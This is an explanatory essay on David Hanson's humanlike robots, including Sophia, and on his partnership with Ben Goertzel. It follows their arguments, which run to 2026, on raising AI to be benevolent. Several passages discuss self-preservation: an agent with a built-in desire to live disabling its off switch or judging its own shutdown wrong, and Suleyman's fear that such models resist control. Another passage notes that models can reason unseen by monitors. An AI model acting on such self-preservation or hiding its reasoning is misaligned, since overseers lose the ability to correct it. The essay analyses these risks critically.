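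Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) gave a gloomier assessment from inside the same company in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on two older models and measured a limited set of bad behaviours, while Lindsey was describing experience across Anthropic's work. Together they suggest that developers can teach character to some extent but can't yet count on it in unfamiliar situations.

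Lindsey also reported that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Researchers who read only a model's words may therefore miss more of what it is doing, and they are turning to tools that inspect its internal activity. Hanson's customers would have no such tools and would have to judge a machine's character by how it talks and smiles.

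### Whether friendliness has to come first

Wang ranked the talk as average among the Summit's presentations. Aaron Saenz, who covered the event for the website Singularity Hub, summarized it in one sentence, roughly that people should teach robots morality before giving them godlike powers. This simplifies Hanson's argument by putting morality before power. In Hanson's loop, both grow together and customers pay for both.

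Saenz also complained that the Summit lacked opposition, though the programme included a debate between the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski and the biologist Dennis Bray on whether machines would soon emulate living systems, and a talk by Bray on what cells can do that robots can't. But doubts about whether powerful AI is possible don't help anyone decide how to make it safe, and on that question Hanson's most serious opponents were the Summit's hosts.

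The Singularity Institute wanted to solve the problem of friendly goals before anyone built AGI rather than rely on trial and error, because a mind far more capable than its makers might not let them correct a mistake. By that reasoning, Hanson's loop is dangerous even if it works as a business, since each round of sales pays for a more capable machine whether or not anyone has learned how to control its goals.

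In a conversation about the institute's strategy, transcribed by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2013), Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling AI friendliness on its own and that he didn't expect that to change. He planned to gather people who could map the theoretical problems and to find the money to fund them. Hanson, by contrast, was counting on millions of shoppers to do much of that work without meaning to.

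Goertzel, who shared a panel with Yudkowsky at the 2010 Summit, attacked the institute's position in a blog post that October. He called it the "Scary Idea" and summarized it as the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a design they can prove safe will very probably end the human race. He thought the institute had never properly argued for this conclusion, though years earlier he had praised Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* as the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in a long time.

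One of its arguments was that most possible minds would not care about people, so an artificial mind probably wouldn't either. Goertzel replied that engineers will design and teach particular systems rather than pick minds at random, which makes some results far more likely than others. He also doubted that an early, roughly childlike system would suddenly advance beyond human control, so he expected researchers to have time to learn from it. He proposed that they build artificial toddlers, video-game characters and household robots, study their ethics as closely as their intelligence, and develop a theory from the results.

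Hanson's robots fit that programme well, and the research on Claude gives Goertzel some support. Kutasov and colleagues found in experiments on real models that explaining good behaviour works better than only demonstrating it. Probably no one could have established that from theory alone in 2010. But the institute's main worry remains, because lessons from a weak system may not hold for a much stronger one. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not know whether their methods will keep working as models become more capable.

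Goertzel's reply also defends testing by researchers, whereas Hanson's loop relies on what customers buy. A researcher who catches a robot toddler lying can publish the result and change the design, but a shopper who enjoys the lie will buy the robot. Hanson Robotics nevertheless combined the two ideas in a later company post. It recommended its robots as platforms for testing AI systems such as Goertzel's OpenCog, and suggested that selling the robots to a wide range of people might be the best way to secure a good singularity.

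## Sophia and the AGI conferences, 2011 to 2026

In 2011 Hanson took his case to engineers in an IEEE Spectrum essay, "Why We Should Build Humanlike Robots". At the Summit he had counted on customers to reward good machines, but in the essay he counted on the machines' upbringing to make them good.

The Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit that follows emerging technologies, reprinted the main passages. Hanson wrote that intelligent machines may eventually become dangerous if people do not humanise them. He said a machine might one day "awaken", meaning gain creative, free and adaptive general intelligence, and that by then it would be too late to ask it to adopt human values. He therefore wanted people to start now to raise robots as kind and loving members of the human family. He admitted that no robot was yet capable of love or compassion.

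He also claimed that people could live in peace with such machines only if the machines had humanlike character. This goes too far, because people have humanlike character and still fight wars, and a machine with narrow goals and no personality might cause no trouble. The Foresight Institute was more careful, saying that friendly AI was important enough to justify exploring several paths and that humanlike robots were "perhaps" one of them.

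### The partnership with Goertzel

In *Sophia is not AGI*, a clip from Lex Fridman's AI podcast, Goertzel describes how he and Hanson came to work together. They met at a futurist conference in about 2007 and found that both wanted a benevolent AGI. Goertzel, who thinks like a mathematician, was looking for an algorithm that would let a system absorb the complicated patterns of human values. Hanson wanted "computational compassion", in which a robot would look people in the eye, they would love it, and it would love them back.

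Soon after the Summit, Hanson and Goertzel were due to speak in the same session of the Humanity+ meeting at Caltech, held on 4 and 5 December 2010. ASIM, a group interested in minds that could run on something other than a brain, posted the programme, which lists them with the neuroscientist Christof Koch and gives the title of Hanson's talk as "TBD". The organisers evidently expected Hanson to speak, but the programme doesn't show whether he did.

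Goertzel moved to Hong Kong in 2011, invited Hanson to lecture there and introduced him to the investors who paid for his company's move. Goertzel then spent a few years as the company's chief scientist and head of software. Hanson would provide the face and the character, and Goertzel hoped OpenCog would eventually provide a mind that could reason. They never fully shared that plan. Goertzel called OpenCog "my thing" and said Hanson preferred approaches closer to biology and saw his robots as a platform for anybody's AI.

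In his essay for Hanson Robotics, Goertzel argued that robots should learn human values by sharing people's lives, because those values were too complex to write down as rules and devices that link brains to computers were not ready. A household robot, for example, might watch how a child reacts when the cat drags in an injured bird. Millions of robots would then pool such lessons through SingularityNET, an online AI marketplace that Goertzel and Hanson helped to found.

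Pooling what robots learn is also dangerous because one bad lesson could reach every robot at once, whereas a child who learns something cruel at home doesn't automatically pass it on to a million others.

Goertzel's first principle of robotics is that the robot is always broken. Glare confused the cameras, and the speech software of the time couldn't handle Hong Kong accents, so the robot sounded stupid. His team settled for what programmers call a walking skeleton, a system with crude but connected parts, which they could improve later.

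Research and show business also conflicted. For AGI, Goertzel would have built a robot toddler that learned words for things it could see. Hanson's new robot had to chat like an adult about sport, the weather and whatever conference it was attending, without experience of any of them.

### Sophia becomes famous

That robot was Sophia, which the company switched on in February 2016. The next month, in a CNBC interview at the South by Southwest festival in Texas, Hanson asked it whether it wanted to destroy humans and added, "Please say no." The robot answered, "OK, I will destroy humans." Hanson laughed and said he took it back, according to Cosmic Log's *AI experts look ahead to artificial general intelligence*.

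The answer was a chatbot error and revealed nothing about the robot's goals. Sophia's enthusiastic statements about helping people in health care and education were no better as evidence, since viewers could not tell whether they reflected good character or a well-written script.

In October 2017 Sophia appeared at the United Nations, and Saudi Arabia announced that it had made the robot a citizen. Hanson says in Buddhistdoor Global's *The Potential of Personhood* that he learned about the citizenship from the news. In The Verge's *Sophia the robot’s co-creator says the bot may not be true AI* (2017), Joanna Bryson, who studies the ethics of AI, called it "obviously bullshit" and asked what it does to people to think they can buy a citizen. Goertzel replied that the country was becoming more progressive and pointed to its decision to let women drive. His only evidence was that the two decisions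 came close together, which doesn't show that honouring a robot helped any Saudi woman.

Hanson's own message was darker at a Fortune conference in Guangzhou in December, as Pressman (2017) reports in *Robot Developer Warns Artificial Intelligence Developments Could Lead to Catastrophe*. Hanson hoped for a "super benevolent" superintelligence but warned that developers rushing towards breakthroughs might neglect benevolence. He said that "we may not survive the next century" and that people should act before anyone could prove they were doomed. The warning fits poorly with his 2010 argument, because competition for customers is one reason developers rush.

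### The charge that Sophia misled the public

In January 2018 Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, attacked an interview with Sophia in Business Insider. He tweeted that the robot was to AI as conjuring is to real magic, proposed the name "Potemkin AI", and accused the publication of complicity in a scam. A reply from the robot's Twitter account said it was "a bit hurt". The Verge's *Facebook’s head of AI really hates Sophia the robot* pointed out that a person had written that tweet. LeCun answered on Facebook, in a post quoted by the Daily Dot, that Sophia was "a puppet" with no feelings, no opinions and no understanding of its own words.

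LeCun was right about the tweet. Since TED, Hanson's case had depended on the difference between displaying a feeling and having one, and the tweet, which came from his own side, blurred that difference. Hanson had also blurred it himself when he told a late-night television host that Sophia was "basically alive".

Sophia combined scripted speech with working AI, according to Goertzel's account in Ghosh's *Facebook's AI boss described Sophia the robot as 'complete b------t'*. It ran a sophisticated chatbot for journalists, recited a prepared script at the United Nations, and sometimes used OpenCog. An audience could not tell which of these it was using. Neural networks helped it to recognise emotions and move its face. National Geographic reports that its makers argued this expressiveness was a feat in itself.

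Nobody in this dispute measured how many people were fooled. The Verge found a Twitter user who sincerely asked whether Sophia wrote its own tweets. A World Economic Forum article (2017) called the robot's slow and wrong answers "irrelevant" because it got enough right to hint at the future. Other commentators were angrier, as Fortune's headline *We're All Getting Played by Sophia the Robot* (2017) suggests.

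Goertzel replied that he had never pretended Sophia had human-level intelligence, and that neither Facebook nor Google had built a machine that did. He also attacked Facebook for helping to spread political misinformation, which might make LeCun a hypocrite but wouldn't make Sophia's publicity honest. His most candid defence came before the quarrel, when he told The Verge that believing AGI had already arrived was a smaller mistake than believing it never would. He expected AGI within five to ten years. That forecast seems much less eccentric in 2026 than it did in 2017, but it can't justify letting people misunderstand Sophia.

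Goertzel, who had pressed the company to be more open, reported Hanson's reply. Hanson didn't much object. He said you can tell people exactly how the robot works and they won't care, because they want the illusion. Goertzel came to agree, and recalled a trial in Austin with a Philip K. Dick robot. His team let people talk to the robot, then showed them the man in the back room who had been typing its answers. Some still insisted they had been talking to Dick.

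If the story is typical, Hanson is right about audiences, but that makes LeCun's complaint more serious. An explanation afterwards can't undo the effect of a performance, so the performers have to take more care from the start. On its website, Hanson Robotics now describes Sophia as partly a ["human-crafted science fiction character"]. This is a fair description, though the company puts it in the robot's own voice.

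### Baby AGI

In 2024 Hanson took his argument to two conferences for people trying to build AGI. In February the Beneficial AGI Summit in Panama City listed him for a panel on software and hardware architectures for a beneficial AGI. Goertzel was the moderator, and the other speakers included the AI researcher Joscha Bach. Hanson presented his own approach to building a beneficial AGI on 16 August at AGI-24, the annual AGI conference, held that year at the University of Washington in Seattle.

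According to GeekWire, Hanson said in the talk that developers must give an AI agent "bio-drives", modelled on the drives that motivate living things. The agent would have a mind, a body, an evolutionary drive and a desire to live. He called this the "whole-organism architecture", or WHOA, because the agent would wake up and say, "Whoa! Where am I?" It would then look for what it had in common with people and other living beings.

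Hanson said the first such agents would be "baby AGI", and people would have to work out how to help them grow up. "Show them love," he said. He told developers not to treat the agents as tools when people need them to be beings.

Hanson thought there would be time for this. He said AGI would not go "foom" right away, using AI researchers' slang for a sudden leap to uncontrollable superintelligence. He had gathered a "little hacker group" to try things and see what worked. Tinkering is sensible as long as the mistakes stay small, but he was only predicting that they would.

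Hanson also addressed the possibility that an agent's desire to live would lead it to alter itself so that nobody could turn it off. He said developers would have to be prudent. That is a thin answer, since he wants them to build in that desire.

He also argued that AGI was urgent, because humanity is exhausting the ecosystem and isn't clever enough to save itself. In his view, "the absence of AGI" is what will kill people. This is almost the reverse of his emphasis in Guangzhou. He now wanted developers to work faster but also to raise their creations patiently, and a laboratory racing to save the planet would be tempted to cut that upbringing short.

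### Koch's objection

In a virtual session after Hanson's, Koch, who now works at the Allen Institute in Seattle, argued that intelligence and consciousness are different things and that today's computers can't be conscious. He accepts integrated information theory, which measures consciousness by a system's causal power and how interconnected its parts are. On this theory, an ordinary computer has almost no causal power, whatever program it runs. Koch compared a simulated mind to a simulated black hole, which doesn't suck in the computer that runs it. He said quantum computers, or neuromorphic ones with circuits modelled on the brain, might do better.

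If Koch is right, Hanson's agent could say "Whoa!" without feeling surprised. Better software wouldn't give it feelings, though different hardware might. But scientists dispute the theory, and some rival accounts hold that the right program would be enough. Koch's objection also doesn't settle whether the agent would be safe, because a machine that feels nothing could still disable its off switch or treat people well.

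Koch gave another reason to distrust appearances. He cited a study suggesting that up to 100,000 patients in the United States may have some consciousness although they don't respond to anything around them. (He has a financial interest in a device to detect such consciousness.) Sophia, by contrast, responds a great deal, but there is no good evidence that the robot is conscious.

### Super wisdom and existential pattern ethics

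In an interview filmed at the same conference, Machine Learning Street Talk's *David Hanson's Vision for Sentient Robots* (2024), Hanson said that a grown-up AGI should have "super wisdom" and not just superintelligence, meaning the best qualities of people without their present limits. His other remarks help to explain the phrase. In Guangzhou he said that a benevolent superintelligence must understand the consequences of its actions for a whole civilisation. He told Deutsche Telekom that human ethics comes from imagination and the motivation to do right by people, as well as from rules. A wise machine, unlike a merely intelligent one, would consider whether its goal was worth reaching as well as how to reach it.

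Hanson proposes "existential pattern ethics" as the basis for the machine's morality. At AGI-24 he had described a self as a few kinds of pattern, including mind, body and the desire to live. The ethics probably means valuing such patterns wherever they occur, in other species as well as in humans, and helping them continue and flourish.

On that reading, the ethics needs a way to settle conflicts between patterns that keep themselves going. The smallpox virus is one such pattern, and few people regret its eradication. An AGI with a desire to live would be another, and it could conclude from the ethics its makers had taught it that shutting it down was wrong.

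### Can people raise a machine like a child?

Hanson had made the comparison with children years before AGI-24. In a 2017 newspaper article, *Why the world needs benevolent robots that can learn to love*, he argued that AI should learn as babies do, through a body and face to face with people. He wrote that babies without company suffer and don't develop properly, whereas robots with rich social lives would grow up well adjusted.

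Babies need affection, but that doesn't mean affection will have the same effect on something else. If a family raised a puppy and a crocodile with equal tenderness, only the puppy would run to meet them at the door. Dogs have been bred for thousands of years to live with people. A human infant brings even more to her upbringing. She is born needing other people, and comfort matters to her because she feels hunger and pain.

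Hanson's bio-drives are meant to supply what the machine lacks. In UN News' *A robot’s ‘father’ discusses progress in artificial intelligence* (2017), he calls himself a sort of "jealous father" and describes plans to program simulated hormones, breathing and other body cycles. In planning this, he concedes that love from people is not enough. He also shifts much of the responsibility from the parents to the engineers, who would have to know which drives make a machine kind. A simulated hormone is a number in a program, and nobody has shown that raising it makes anything matter to the machine.

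Infants are also weak. When a two-year-old refuses to go to bed, her father can carry her there, and he has many years to teach her before she can overpower him. Some children from loving homes still become cruel adults, but other people can usually stop them. A superintelligent machine might be too powerful to stop, and its owners could make thousands of copies before anyone noticed the fault.

Goertzel sees part of this problem when he says that nobody can know what a mind ten times cleverer will do, just as his dog can't predict what he will do tomorrow. He recommends a loving upbringing as the best available way to improve the odds of a benevolent AI. That is easier to defend than Hanson's hope in the newspaper article that love would "assure" one.

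Hanson also wrote in 2017 that developers couldn't just feed algorithms with data from the web, because babies don't learn that way. The leading AI models of 2026 learned largely from such data, without a body or a face. Great intelligence evidently doesn't require learning the way a child does, though caring about people may still require something more than this training.

### Suleyman's opposite advice

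Hanson wants people to start treating AIs as potential persons before anyone knows whether they are conscious. He told Buddhistdoor Global that people rightly treat infants as persons because of what they can become. (Infants can also already suffer, which is a good reason by itself.) He offered a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is a good bet even for a doubter. If AIs may one day be capable of compassion, he argued, people should prepare to nurture them because "we have nothing to lose."

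In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, criticizes Anthropic, whose constitution for Claude leaves open whether the model is a moral patient, a being whose interests count for their own sake. Suleyman holds that AIs feel nothing. He fears that a model which learns in training that it may be conscious will act as if it had rights, and that people may be unable to control such a model once it is smarter than they are. In December, EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026) reported that he said Microsoft would not adopt welfare measures like Anthropic's.

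Suleyman's fear doesn't depend on his certainty about consciousness, because a machine could be wrong about having feelings and still resist being switched off. Hanson's answer about the off switch at AGI-24 supports Suleyman on this point.

Anthropic's experiments offer some evidence against Suleyman's view, since training on the constitution and on stories of admirable AIs made Claude models behave better. But the researchers did not test the passages about welfare separately, so Suleyman could still be right about those.

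How people treat a machine is also a separate decision from what they train it to believe about itself. A company could forbid users to torment its models without teaching the models that they have a right to keep running. Hanson's plan goes much further than Anthropic's because he would deliberately build in a desire to live, and Suleyman's warning applies especially to that plan.

### Recent statements and the Hong Kong concert

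One of Hanson's latest long interviews, YPO's *Face to Face with the Future*, was online by August 2025. He told YPO, a network of chief executives, that a human face can be a powerful tool for building trust between people and machines. He also discussed the "profound risks" of superintelligence and what could happen if people misuse it. These subjects are connected in robots like Sophia, because people who trust a robot's face will also trust whatever software controls it.

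UN News asked Sophia in 2017 where it would be in five years, and the robot's answer included "maybe being a famous stage entertainer". On 29 April 2026 it sang three songs with the Hong Kong Baptist University Symphony Orchestra at the university's seventieth anniversary concert. The conductor, Johnny Poon, had seen a video of Sophia singing and holding what he considered an intelligent conversation, and wondered how it would sound with a live orchestra.

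*Meet Sophia the singing robot, as Hong Kong leads the way* (Ho, 2026) reports that Sophia introduced one song by telling the crowd it had helped write the song when "a close friend of ours" was feeling low. *Robot sings with live orchestra in AI-themed concert in Hong Kong* (Mishra, 2026) quotes another remark, in which Sophia said that it doesn't experience emotions "the same way humans do" but wants to simulate the connection. This is more candid than the tweet about being hurt, but the wording still suggests that Sophia has emotions of some other kind, which LeCun had denied eight years earlier.

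Ho compared the performance to that of a promising young diva. Baterna (2026), in *Live Hong Kong Concert Highlights How Creepy Humanoid Robots Really Are*, found the robot's expressions eerie and blamed the uncanny valley. The university had said it wanted the audience to think about "reality, existence, and embodiment". Ho and Baterna are journalists giving their own impressions, and neither reports a survey of the audience.
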